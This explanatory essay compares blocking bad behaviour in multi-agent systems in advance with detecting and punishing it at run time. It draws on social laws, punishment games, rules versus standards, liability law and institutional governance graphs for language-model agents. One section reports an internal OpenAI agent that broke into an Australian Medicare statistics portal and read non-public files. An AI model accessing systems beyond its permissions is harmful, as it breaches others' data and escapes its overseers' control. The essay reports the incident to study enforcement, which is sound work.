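# Detecting and punishing bad behaviour in multi-agent systems at run time, and how this can reduce design-time specification

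## What run-time enforcement is and how it differs from design in advance

Run-time enforcement keeps order among autonomous computer programs that share an environment by setting rules, watching what the programs do, and punishing those that break the rules. With design in advance, the designers instead make bad behaviour impossible before the programs start, either by writing every program to follow the rules or by building an environment in which no program can break them. Similarly, a railway company can install ticket gates in front of its platforms or leave the platforms open and send inspectors to check tickets.

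Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have studied whether to prevent bad behaviour by design or to detect and punish it at run time, first for robots and trading programs and more recently for agents that run on large language models.

### Agents, norms and sanctions

In this field, an agent is a program that acts without a person steering each step. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) restates the classic list of an agent's properties: it controls its own actions and internal state, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and communicates with other agents. A multi-agent system consists of several agents acting in a shared environment, each with its own goals or instructions.

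The hard cases are open systems, in which different parties build the agents and nobody can inspect their internals. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) adds that the components of an open system are unknown in advance and change over time, so the designer has to write rules without knowing which agents will take part.

Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or withdraw it. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues compare this relationship to that of a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. If the filing breaks the rules, the owner normally bears the consequences. Similarly, a fine on a trading agent ultimately falls on its operator.

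A norm states what agents must, may or must not do, and agents can break it. Noriega and colleagues point out that a constraint no agent could violate would look more like a law of physics than a norm. A violation is an action or outcome that breaks a norm in force. A monitor is the component or agent that observes behaviour and reports violations, such as the inspector on the railway.

A sanction is a consequence the system attaches to a violation. In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti (2008) give examples such as a lower reputation score, the loss of permission to perform certain actions, a change of role and, as a last step, expulsion. They see sanctions mainly as a deterrent, but a sanction can also compensate whoever suffered the damage or keep a dangerous agent out.

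Design time is the period before the agents start acting, and run time is the period during which they act.

### Building in, blocking and punishing

Suppose the passengers are software agents and the norm requires a ticket on the platform. If the company wrote all the agents, it could program each one to always buy a ticket before entering the platform, and it would need no equipment at the station. But in an open system, the company does not write all the agents.

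Gates move the effort from the passenger to the station. The company no longer has to care how a passenger program works, because a passenger without a ticket does not get through. The technical literature calls this kind of blocking regimentation. Using inspectors instead is called enforcement, and it leaves the forbidden action possible. A passenger can walk onto the platform without a ticket, but an inspector may notice and issue a fine. Noriega and colleagues credit the distinction, in its technical form, to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who wrote together about law and computer systems.

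To block violations, the gate needs a test it can apply before every action. An inspector can come later and check only some of the passengers, but the inspector must be able to see the violation, and the passenger (or the operator behind it) must have something to lose.

In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues wrote the station as a short program that uses both mechanisms together. The program begins with one passenger who is off the platform, out of the train and without a ticket. The passenger can enter the platform, buy a ticket or board the train. One rule makes being on the platform without a ticket a violation, and another attaches a fine of 10 euros to that violation. A third rule marks being in the train without a ticket with a special symbol that the system never allows to become true.

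Each time the passenger attempts an action, the system works out the resulting state and applies the rules to it. If the special symbol appears, the system blocks the action. If only the ordinary violation appears, the system allows the action and imposes the fine. So the passenger can walk onto the platform without a ticket and be fined 10 euros, but it cannot board the train until it has bought a ticket. To fine the passenger for boarding without a ticket instead of preventing it, the programmer would replace one symbol and add one line for the new fine.

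The program assumes that the system observes every action and automatically fines every violation, whereas a real inspector misses people. Dastani and colleagues also do not assume that passengers can reason about the norms. This makes no difference to a gate but matters a great deal for a fine, because sanctions deter only agents that can take them into account, as Fornara and Colombetti note.

### How the field came to allow violations

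The early work had no mechanism for blocking or detecting violations at run time. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a project to populate a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, which different members of the department would program individually. No single person could write all the programs. But if everyone programmed freely and the robots resolved conflicts as they met, a central arbiter might be overwhelmed with requests, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are restrictions that the designers fix before the robots start moving and that every programmer obeys and can count on others to obey. The simplest example, "Keep to the right of the path", prevents all head-on collisions without an arbiter.

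Shoham and Tennenholtz then proved what such laws can achieve on an idealised grid of n rows and n columns, where robots receive destinations at random times. Their first law sends every robot along one snaking route through every point of the grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a neighbouring point. Their second law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and prescribes an exact path inside each block. If the robots can see their immediate neighbours and are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t time units on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of length n therefore takes up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid, which is a modest delay for a guarantee against collisions.

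The second law has eight clauses, all governing movement. Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that the law may look strange at first, and that one clause has no everyday counterpart but is crucial to the proofs. They also asked whether a computer could find useful laws, given a description of what the agents can do and which states they must be able to reach. This problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of states. They did not think this ruled out the approach, because a designer has to find the law only once as long as the system does not change.

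All of these guarantees depend on every agent obeying the rules, but nothing is in place to check that they do. The paper ends with the questions of what happens if some agents disobey and how vulnerable the society is to rogue agents.

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a hypothetical warehouse in which robots from several designers obey traffic laws and return every tool to its storage place. The arrangement works until a new designer, under pressure from his bosses for better performance, builds a robot that does not return tools. This saves his robot time but causes other robots to fail at their tasks. The social law even helps the new designer, because he can use it to predict exactly how the law-abiding robots will behave.

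The remedy divides agents into controllable ones, which the original designer programs, and uncontrollable ones, which the designer does not. Some controllable agents are programmed to punish any agent that deviates, and every agent knows this. If the punishment is well designed, agents gain nothing by deviating, so the punishers never have to act. Earlier laws were designed on the assumption that agents would obey, whereas this approach gives them a reason to. It assumes that uncontrollable agents maximise their expected payoff and that violators act alone rather than in teams.

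Tennenholtz (1998) instead studied stable laws, which no rational agent gains by breaking. He observed that the theory of social laws had neglected stability, even though some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. If a railway's ticket rule were stable, the railway would need no inspectors, because passengers would want tickets anyway.

Electronic institutions, which go back to work by Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra in the late 1990s, had a more practical aim, which was to let programs that had never dealt with one another do business. The standard example is a Spanish fish market. As d'Inverno and colleagues describe it, agents move between "scenes" such as registration, the auction and payment. They act only by sending messages, and a message takes effect only if the protocol allows it from that role at that moment. In an ascending auction, for example,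 every bid must be higher than the one before. The institution only filters what agents attempt and does not interfere with their internal workings.

This puts a gate at every step. Dastani and colleagues criticised it because agents could never violate a norm in ISLANDER and AMELI, the tools for specifying and running such institutions. The criticism seems fair to the tools but less fair to the idea, since d'Inverno and colleagues say their model is compatible with enforcement processes and point to extensions that add them.

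Research on normative multi-agent systems started from norms that agents can violate. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give two definitions from workshops in the field. Under the 2005 definition, agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system specifies how far agents may modify them. The 2007 definition adds mechanisms for detecting violations and enforcing norms. The norm implementation problem, as Grossi and colleagues call it, is how to make agents comply. Some norms can only be implemented through enforcement, because the system can't prevent violations. For example, a library can require borrowers to return books within two weeks, but it has no gate that could make them do so.

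d’Inverno and colleagues list three arguments that researchers give for norms that agents can break. Conventional legal systems work this way, and software will probably have to fit into them. An agent sometimes serves the common goal better by breaking a norm. And autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot choose to disobey. The third comes close to assuming its conclusion. The second carries more weight for a designer: an open platform lets somebody without a ticket run to help a passenger who has fallen, and a gate does not.

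Programmers of classical agents wrote down beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Bădică and colleagues explain that a language-model agent's behaviour comes instead from its training and the prompts it receives, and that the same prompt may produce different responses. Building in good behaviour is therefore less dependable than it was for classical agents, even for a company that deploys all the agents itself. However, the case for punishment is also somewhat weaker. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that their agents calculate payoffs, but nobody can assume this of a language model, so experiments are needed to find out whether a fine changes its behaviour.

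### The enforcement cycle

A norm has a life cycle. Noriega and colleagues describe how regulations come into force, are obeyed or disobeyed, and are enforced, updated and repealed. The designer of an enforcement system works through five steps and then repeats them.

1. State the norm. The company forbids passengers to be on a platform without a ticket. It does not know at design time who will travel or when, so the norm has to refer to a role and to a type of event. Fornara and Colombetti write norms in this form, and at run time their system turns each norm into commitments of particular agents once the event occurs.
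2. Observe. Inspectors walk the platforms and check all passengers or some of them.
3. Judge. Somebody decides whether what the inspector saw breaks the norm, and who is responsible. A passenger without a ticket may have dodged the fare, or the ticket machine may have been out of order.
4. Sanction. The passenger pays a fine. One violation can also have several consequences: in an auction that Fornara and Colombetti describe, an auctioneer who fails to lower the price in time owes a fine, while the system may set the price itself and reduce the auctioneer's reputation.
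5. Revise. If most fines turn out to fall on people who met a broken machine, the company changes the norm or repairs the machines. Grossi and colleagues suggest that a system which registers frequent violations of a norm could let the agents vote on whether to change or retract it.

The first step still happens at design time, and so does the choice of monitor and sanction. A company that hires inspectors designs a norm and a procedure for handling violations, instead of a station where violations cannot happen.

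### An invented marketplace

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier than the railway does. In an online marketplace, seller agents post 1,000 listings a day. Different operators build and run these agents, and the marketplace cannot inspect them. Its norm forbids false product claims. An agent that describes a leaky jacket as waterproof violates this norm and earns its seller 40 credits (the marketplace's own currency) more than an honest listing would have.

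The marketplace cannot build honesty into agents that it does not write. It can block a listing that has no price, because the price is an entry in its own software. Noriega and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a bank, which can make it impossible to overdraw an account in its own records but cannot prevent a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, the marketplace's software cannot check whether a jacket keeps out the rain. To block false claims, the marketplace would have to examine the product behind each of the 1,000 listings before publishing it.

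Under enforcement, it publishes the listings, checks the claims afterwards, and sanctions sellers whose claims turn out to be false. The size of the sanction needed to offset the 40 credits depends on how many false claims its monitor catches.

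## Why punishing violations can save work at design time

The marketplace could try to list every kind of false claim and forbid each one. The list would cover leaky jackets that sellers call waterproof and used phones that they call new, and it would be out of date as soon as somebody listed a product its authors had not thought of. Alternatively, the marketplace could publish a single sentence, "the product that arrives must match its listing", and punish sellers who break it. The case for expecting this to take less work has four premises:

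1. In an open system, nobody can list all the bad behaviours in advance.
2. A norm about outcomes covers many ways of causing a bad outcome, including ways nobody listed.
3. Agents that want to avoid sanctions work out for themselves how to comply.
4. Somebody has to judge only the cases that actually occur.

### Why the list is never complete

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that designers can write constraints for every situation only in small, controlled environments. The electronic fish market is such an environment because its agents can only send messages, but a marketplace for physical goods is not.

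LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, use an analogy with neural networks to estimate how fast the list of rules would grow. Many neural networks compute functions made up of linear pieces, and a person could in principle write out each piece as an explicit rule. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. LaCroix and Bengio infer that the number of rules needed to approximate a principle such as "do no harm" also grows, possibly exponentially, as agents gain more ways to act. The analogy does not establish how many rules a marketplace needs, since a much shorter list that is slightly wrong might be good enough.

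Their other argument explains why being "slightly wrong" can do a lot of damage. An agent that maximises profit within explicit limits tends to end up exactly at one of them. LaCroix and Bengio cite a theorem for linear problems, but concede that in other problems the best solution may lie well inside the limits. For companies, they ask whether a firm would earn more if a law disappeared. The answer is often yes, since large firms lobby to remove laws. If the marketplace defines "waterproof" as surviving ten minutes of rain, it should expect sellers to offer jackets that leak soon afterwards. Even a few gaps in a list of rules can therefore do a lot of damage, because profit-seeking agents look for them.

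Economists met the same problem in contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a complete contract as one that specifies what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars concluded decades ago that people can rarely write one. The parties fail to foresee some circumstances, and others are not worth the effort of thinking through and drafting. A court also could not verify some of the facts that matter to the parties. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the instructions designers give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that better drafting will not fix this.

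They illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward depends only on boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person hired under a contract with the same wording would walk around the vase, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts, employers and custom add an unwritten term about vases to her contract and back it with penalties.

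Adding a clause about vases would not solve the problem, because the clause would need exceptions. Suppose the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, and delivering it in time requires breaking the vase. Most people would then want the vase broken, unless perhaps it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will harm them. Each exception brings further exceptions, and a designer would have to think of them all at design time.

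Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe contracts that the parties deliberately leave incomplete. If a third party will know more after the event than the drafters do now, it can be better to let that third party fill the gap. The marketplace does something similar when it publishes one sentence and judges disputes later.

The analogy has two weak points. First, the box carrier avoids the vase because she can predict what a court or an employer would say if she broke it, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open how to build a machine that can do the same. A language model is probably better placed to do so than the box-carrying robot, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about breakages and blame. Second, the carrier's courts and customs existed before anyone hired her, whereas a marketplace for software agents has to do the work of building its own institutions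 or borrowing someone else's.

### Leaving compliance to the agents

The norm that products must match their listings covers a doctored photograph, a forged test certificate and a parcel containing the wrong jacket, so the marketplace does not need a separate rule for each. It also does not have to say how sellers should comply. One seller may test its jackets, another may ask the manufacturer, and a third may delete the word "waterproof" from its listing. Each operator knows its own stock and agent better than the marketplace does, so it can usually find the cheapest way to comply.

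It may also find a way that the marketplace dislikes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a result in economics about agents with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers paid by test scores teach to the test, and mechanics paid for each completed repair recommend needless repairs. Similarly, sellers who fear fines for false claims may publish listings that claim almost nothing, which would obey the norm but leave buyers worse informed than before.

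Brafman and Tennenholtz worked out when self-interested agents would prefer to obey a social law. In their warehouse example, some of the designer's own robots punish violators. They model this as a large population in which agents repeatedly meet in random pairs. If both agents in a pair obey the law, each earns 2. If only one breaks it, the violator earns 10 and the other loses 10. If both break it, each loses 5. An agent that meets an obedient partner therefore earns 8 more by breaking the law than by obeying it.

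A punisher obeys the law until it detects a violator, and from then on it breaks the law too whenever it meets that violator. The violator then gets −5 from the encounter instead of the 2 it would have earned in an obedient society. Let q be the share of punishers among the agents that a violator may meet, and suppose that all the others obey. Breaking the law does not pay if

(1 − q) × 10 + q × (−5) < 2,

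which means that q must be greater than 8/15. A designer with 100 agents would have to make at least 54 of them punishers. This is a lot of police, but a harsher punishment reduces the number. If a punisher could push the violator's payoff down to −40, then 17 out of 100 would be enough.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also proved that a designer can find the harshest punishment in any two-agent game of this kind by treating the punisher's only goal as making the violator's payoff as low as possible. The designer then solves the resulting game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This saves specification work because the designer computes one punishing strategy for each role in the game and does not need a separate response to every trick a violator might invent.

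A designer who relies on punishment still has a reason to choose the law carefully, because some laws need fewer punishers than others. In a second example, three laws are equally good for the group. Under one, both agents hold back and earn 0. Under each of the other two, one side takes 10 at the other's expense, but agents land on either side at random, so this evens out over time. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula, the law that requires both to hold back works only if more than two thirds of the population are punishers. For either of the others, more than one third is enough, because an agent has less to gain by cheating.

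The result requires that agents maximise their payoff and know about the punishment, that nobody can change the punishment, and that the punishers never break down and see or hear about the outcome of encounters. Brafman and Tennenholtz remark that the agents themselves need little intelligence to maximise their payoff, since it is enough that their designers choose programs that serve the designers' own interests. Similarly, even if the threat of a fine doesn't change a language model's behaviour, an operator who pays the fine has a reason to change the model's instructions or replace the model.

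When all the assumptions hold, no cases need judging. In a real marketplace, some do, because monitors miss violations and operators miscalculate. The comparison must therefore include the work of judging them. Some harms are also too serious to leave to punishment afterwards.

### Rules, standards and the cost of each case

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance exactly what agents must not do, such as calling a jacket waterproof that has not passed a particular laboratory test. A standard states a general requirement that somebody applies case by case, such as "a listing must not mislead a reasonable buyer".

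*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to settle their content before anybody acts. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding what they may do and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. A lawmaker writes a rule once, but the extra cost of using a standard recurs with every case, so the advantage of rules grows with the number of cases.

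Suppose the marketplace needs 400 hours to write a detailed rule on product claims and 0.01 hours (36 seconds) to apply it to each case, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 0.25 hours to apply. The standard saves 390 hours of writing but takes 0.24 hours longer per case, so it takes less time overall for up to 390 / 0.24 = 1,625 cases. If automated judging cuts the time to apply the standard to 0.02 hours, the difference per case falls to 0.01 hours and that limit rises to 39,000 cases.

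| Cases | Detailed rule (hours) | Standard (hours) | Standard with automated judging (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 401 | 35 | 12 |
| 1,625 | 416 | 416 | 42.5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2,510 | 210 |
| 39,000 | 790 | 9,760 | 790 |
| 100,000 | 1,400 | 25,010 | 2,010 |

How long the standard requires less total work depends on which listings the marketplace judges. If it judged all 1,000 new listings every day, the standard would lose its advantage on the second day without automation and after 39 days with it. If it judged only listings that buyers complain about, at ten complaints a day, the standard would keep its advantage for about five months without automation and for more than ten years with it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that somebody has to judge only the cases that occur. Effective sanctions strengthen the argument because they reduce the number of cases.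 At one complaint a day, the standard would keep its advantage for almost four and a half years even without automation.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. The marketplace could write a crude rule in an afternoon by banning the word "waterproof" altogether. Honest sellers couldn't use the word either, but if most buyers didn't mind, the standard should be compared with this ban rather than with the 400-hour rule.

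So far the calculation counts only the marketplace's own hours. If 150 operators each need one hour more to understand the standard than to read the rule, those 150 hours lower the break-even point from 1,625 cases to 1,000. Kaplow also points out that agents are more likely to act as a rule's drafters intended when they can easily find out what it requires. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) applies the same concern to AI agents, which have to act before they know whether someone will later find that they met the standard. The paper nevertheless describes rules as too brittle to specify what agents should do in complex environments. Some of the uncertainty should fade as agents see which sellers the marketplace sanctions.

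Standards are also open to manipulation. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, analysed a regulator that does not know how much compliance costs the firms it regulates. Under a standard, the firms act first, and the regulator uses what it learns about their costs from those actions to set more suitable requirements. Firms that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust. A firm that is large relative to the market will also choose its early actions to influence the final requirement, which it cannot do under a rule. For example, an operator with a third of all jacket listings could call every jacket "rain-ready" so that the phrase looked like normal trade language by the time somebody had to judge it.

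Experiments can test whether automated judging can be both cheap and good enough. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is seriously injured in a car her friend is driving, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. In some versions the judge sits in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In others the judge sits in South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The human judges did so 52% of the time and seemed reluctant to apply the cap.

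This is good evidence that a language model can apply a standard consistently, but it applies only partly to the marketplace. The experiment's designers built the standard to have one correct answer, the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the law is so definite, and suggest some judges may have been using the discretion that a standard is supposed to give. The marketplace needs a standard for cases that nobody foresaw, and many of those have no agreed answer.

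The file also already contained findings of fact, so neither the judges nor GPT-5 had to investigate. For a jacket, much of the quarter of an hour may go into finding out whether it leaks, and reading case files faster doesn't shorten that work. If automation cuts the time per case only to 0.13 hours, the break-even point is 3,250 cases, far below 39,000.

### The Complexity Reduction Thesis

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explicitly claim that, for language-model agents, specifying one institution is easier than making sure that many agents have the right preferences. They call this the Complexity Reduction Thesis. Their institution is a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have (for example active, warned, fined and suspended) and the events that move it from one to another. One program compares the public record of agents' actions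 with a list of prohibited actions, and a second applies the sanctions.

Pierucci and colleagues support the thesis by counting checks. To trust N agents on the basis of their internals, a designer has to inspect each agent and each pair, since two agents that behave well alone may misbehave together. That takes N + N(N − 1)/2 checks, or 125,250 for 500 sellers and 500,500 for 1,000. The governance graph needs checking only once, however many agents it governs, to confirm that its standings cover the behaviour that matters, that the transitions happen reliably, and that the sanctions exceed the gains from violations. After that, the system only has to track each agent's standing, which takes N observations. The charts are also small. They have an estimated 3 or so parameters for two standings, about 9 for three, and 18 or more for four.

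The counting is correct, but it compares the institution with inspecting agents from inside, which the operator of an open system cannot do. The marketplace cannot inspect even one seller agent this way, let alone 125,000 combinations. Other external measures, such as the check that blocks a listing without a price, also take the same work to specify for ten sellers as for ten thousand. So the thesis gives a good reason to govern agents from outside, but it is little help in deciding whether to punish violations or block them.

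One check of the graph also seems unlikely to be enough, because whether a sanction exceeds the gain from a violation depends on who is taking part. A fine that deters a seller with 40 credits to gain will not deter a newcomer who can gain 400, even if the graph has not changed. The problem of pairs also remains. If two sellers coordinate, a detector has to recognise this from public records, and it may have to compare sellers with one another to do so.

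Pierucci and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the choice among possible graphs "transfers the alignment problem from agent design to institutional design", and that easier checking requires design effort. The best graph also varies with the setting. A market may need several levels of sanction to distinguish experiments with prices from a cartel, while a forum may need quick removal because a slow response allows irreversible harm.

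A companion paper gives an idea of how much there is to design. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built a governance graph for a simulated market with two firms and two products, and found much less collusion with it than without it. Besides the chart of standings, they had to specify:

- detectors that turn quantities, prices and market shares into evidence of collusion
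- a program that selects a response from the evidence and the firm's current standing
- a schedule of fines, and rules for earning and spending credits for good behaviour
- waiting periods, expiry dates and routes back to good standing
- the form of the notices that the firms receive

The experiment shows that such an institution can work. But for two firms, the formula for checking agents gives only three checks, so a market of this size cannot show that the institution saves specification effort.

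Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the graph small because every additional standing or parameter adds overhead and gives agents something new to exploit. They expect the same graph to be useful for auctions, shared resources or online forums once the detectors are adjusted. If they are right, designers can reuse the graph but will have to rework detection for each new setting.

### Effort saved, postponed and moved

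A sceptic can object that enforcement leaves the total amount of work unchanged. Designers write fewer prohibitions, but somebody has to build detectors, decide how much evidence is enough, set penalties and hear appeals. Brafman and Tennenholtz admit that their punishing robots, which must detect violations and switch strategies, are harder to program than robots that simply obey.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose a scheme that requires more design work. They distinguish four kinds of intentional violation and want the system to handle each one differently. If a driverless taxi speeds only to save time, the system fines it. If it speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency, the system waives the fine. If somebody openly breaks a norm to protest against it, the system sanctions them but also records the protest as a possible reason to change the norm. If an owner has his car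 always speed to show that he can afford the fines, the system sanctions him and doesn't count his violations as a reason to change the norm. Designers have to specify all four procedures and a way to tell the cases apart. A device that made speeding impossible would need none of this, but it would also slow down the taxi carrying the patient.

The objection is right that this work exists, but the amounts aren't necessarily equal. Whether they are depends on what happens to each hour the designers no longer spend on the detailed rule.

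Some specification work never has to be done, because the situation it would cover never arises. For example, if no seller ever lists an inflatable boat, the marketplace never has to decide what "unsinkable" means.

Other hours of work are only postponed. Nobody at the marketplace considers second-hand tents until a buyer complains about one, and an adjudicator then spends a quarter of an hour on the case. Postponing the work can be worthwhile even when it saves no time, because the adjudicator can examine an actual tent, whereas the author of a rule would have had to imagine one. But the time spent on cases adds up, and after 1,625 of them the standard has taken as many hours as the rule would have.

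The remaining hours shift to work on detectors, evidence thresholds, penalties and appeals, or to operators who have to work out what a vague norm means. If the marketplace enforces a rule by punishment, the rule needs some of this work too, so only the extra work that the standard needs counts. In the invented example, every 24 hours of extra set-up work lowers the break-even point by 100 cases. With automated judging, a single extra hour has the same effect. If the marketplace spends 200 hours building and testing its automated judge, the break-even point falls from 39,000 cases to 19,000.

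Shifting effort from writing rules to setting up enforcement can still save work later, because several norms can share the same set-up. For example, an appeals procedure built for claims about jackets can also handle disputes about late delivery. Suppose that ten norms share 300 hours of set-up work. Ten standards then take 400 hours in total before the first case, compared with 4,000 hours for ten detailed rules. But if each norm needs its own detector, this saving could shrink quickly.

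To find out which of these happens, a researcher could run two copies of the same marketplace with the same seller agents and products. One copy would use a detailed rule and the other a standard with sanctions. The researcher would log the hours people spend writing norms, building detection, penalties and appeals, and judging cases, plus the hours operators spend understanding the norms. Buyers would have to suffer about the same amount of harm in both copies, because otherwise a marketplace could appear to save work only by overlooking most false claims.

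If effort has only moved, the second copy will need fewer hours for writing norms but about as many more for building detectors and procedures, so the two copies' totals will already be close on opening day. If effort has been postponed, the second copy will start with a much lower total, and the gap will shrink a little with every case. If effort has been saved, the gap will last. The experiment has to run long enough to distinguish the last two outcomes, which still look alike after 100 cases.

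Pierucci and colleagues propose measuring the difficulty of alignment by counting the graph's standings, transitions and parameters. That is easier than logging hours, but it would miss most of the difference in work, since a detector that took an afternoon to write and one that took three months may each add only one transition to the count. Adding more norms to both copies of the marketplace and recording the hours each one takes would be more informative. If the tenth norm takes 20 hours in the second marketplace, including its detector, and 400 in the first, enforcement saves specification work even if it saved none on the first norm.

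## Choosing what to block outright and what to punish afterwards

The marketplace can use different methods for different behaviours. It can block listings that have no price, fine sellers for false claims about jackets, and ignore spelling mistakes. But punishment saves specification work only for violations that the marketplace can allow to happen first, so its designers have to sort behaviours into these groups before they write the norms.

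### Four criteria from accident law

Legislators face a similar choice with dangerous activities. They can regulate safety in advance, for example by requiring fire exits, or let victims sue for damages after an accident. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the offender could pay for the harm, whether the offender might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

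A regulator has to know which precautions are worth taking. Liability works better when the people who create the risk know more than the regulator, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Sellers know their jackets better than the marketplace does, which favours punishing false claims. The marketplace knows its own payment system better than any seller does, so it is well placed to decide in advance which transfers to allow.

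A fine deters less when the offender can't pay it in full. A seller with 100 credits in its account risks only those 100 credits, whether it causes harm worth 100 or 10,000. The problem is worse if an operator can abandon an indebted account and open a new one.

Fines also have to be larger when some violations go undetected. A fine of 40 credits would cancel the seller's gain if the marketplace caught every false claim, but if it catches one in five, the fine has to be 200 credits, which the seller with 100 credits cannot pay.

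Punishment often takes less work than blocking, because a gate has to check every action while a court hears only the cases that arise. If examining a jacket takes a quarter of an hour, checking all 1,000 daily listings takes 250 hours a day, while checking only the ten that buyers complain about takes two and a half. But when software can do the check in a few milliseconds, checking every listing takes less time than settling a single dispute.

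Shavell thought societies had broadly applied these criteria sensibly, leaving the risk of ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly constraining activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) then showed why neither method is always better than the other. Regulation misses the right level of risk because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability misses it because some offenders escape suit or cannot pay in full. Using both is generally better than using either alone. The marketplace could combine them for waterproof jackets by blocking any listing that uses the word "waterproof" without a test certificate attached, and punishing sellers who forge certificates.

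The comparison with software is imperfect because a landlord can ignore a fire code, but an agent cannot get past a working gate. Shavell's regulator therefore still needs inspectors. Blocking is more reliable than ordinary regulation, but a gate's mistakes are also more serious, because an agent has no way around a gate that wrongly blocks a legitimate action.

### Harm that a penalty cannot undo

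A refund makes up for most of the harm from a leaky jacket, but software agents can also quickly cause harm that no payment reverses. Deciding what to block and what to punish afterwards therefore requires two more criteria: whether anyone can reverse the harm, and how much of it an agent can do before anyone reacts.

An incident in Australia in June 2026 illustrates both. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

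OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information, so the damage seems to have been limited. But nobody can make copied files secret again, and the same would have been true of patient records.

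By Shavell's criteria, the difficulty was the chance that OpenAI would escape punishment, not its wealth, since it could presumably pay a large fine. The agency learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. Even a fine that was certain to be imposed would have come far too late to interrupt the agent.

Speed also matters when each violation is small. Suppose a seller agent posts ten false listings an hour and the marketplace's monitor takes a day to react. By then the agent has posted 240 false listings and gained 9,600 credits. The marketplace could suspend the seller sooner, or it could block new sellers from posting more than five listings a day, which doesn't require judging whether any particular listing is false.

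Whatever kept the agent out of the first institute did not stop it from trying elsewhere. When each website controls its own access, a persistent agent can look for the one with the weakest controls. A restriction on the agent's own network access would cover all of them, but only the operator can install it. A penalty gives the operator a reason to do so.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), the government decided in November to make breach reports compulsory and create a regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also mentions plans for "significant penalties". None of this undoes the June breach, but compulsory reports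 would make companies less likely to escape punishment, and penalties would make it more expensive to run internal agents without safeguards.

### What a gate can enforce

For some norms, violations should be blocked, but doing so is hard or impossible. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) identified these norms in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, using a mathematical model of a gate that they call a guard. A guard is a function that takes the history of the system so far and returns the set of states the system may enter next. Because this set depends on the history, a guard can allow an action at one time and block it at another. For example, the marketplace can let a seller withdraw a buyer's payment only after the courier has confirmed delivery.

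A good guard never lets the system break the norm, never rules out behaviour that complies with it, and always leaves at least one way to continue. Alechina and colleagues call enforcement perfect if the guard allows every compliant course of events and no others.

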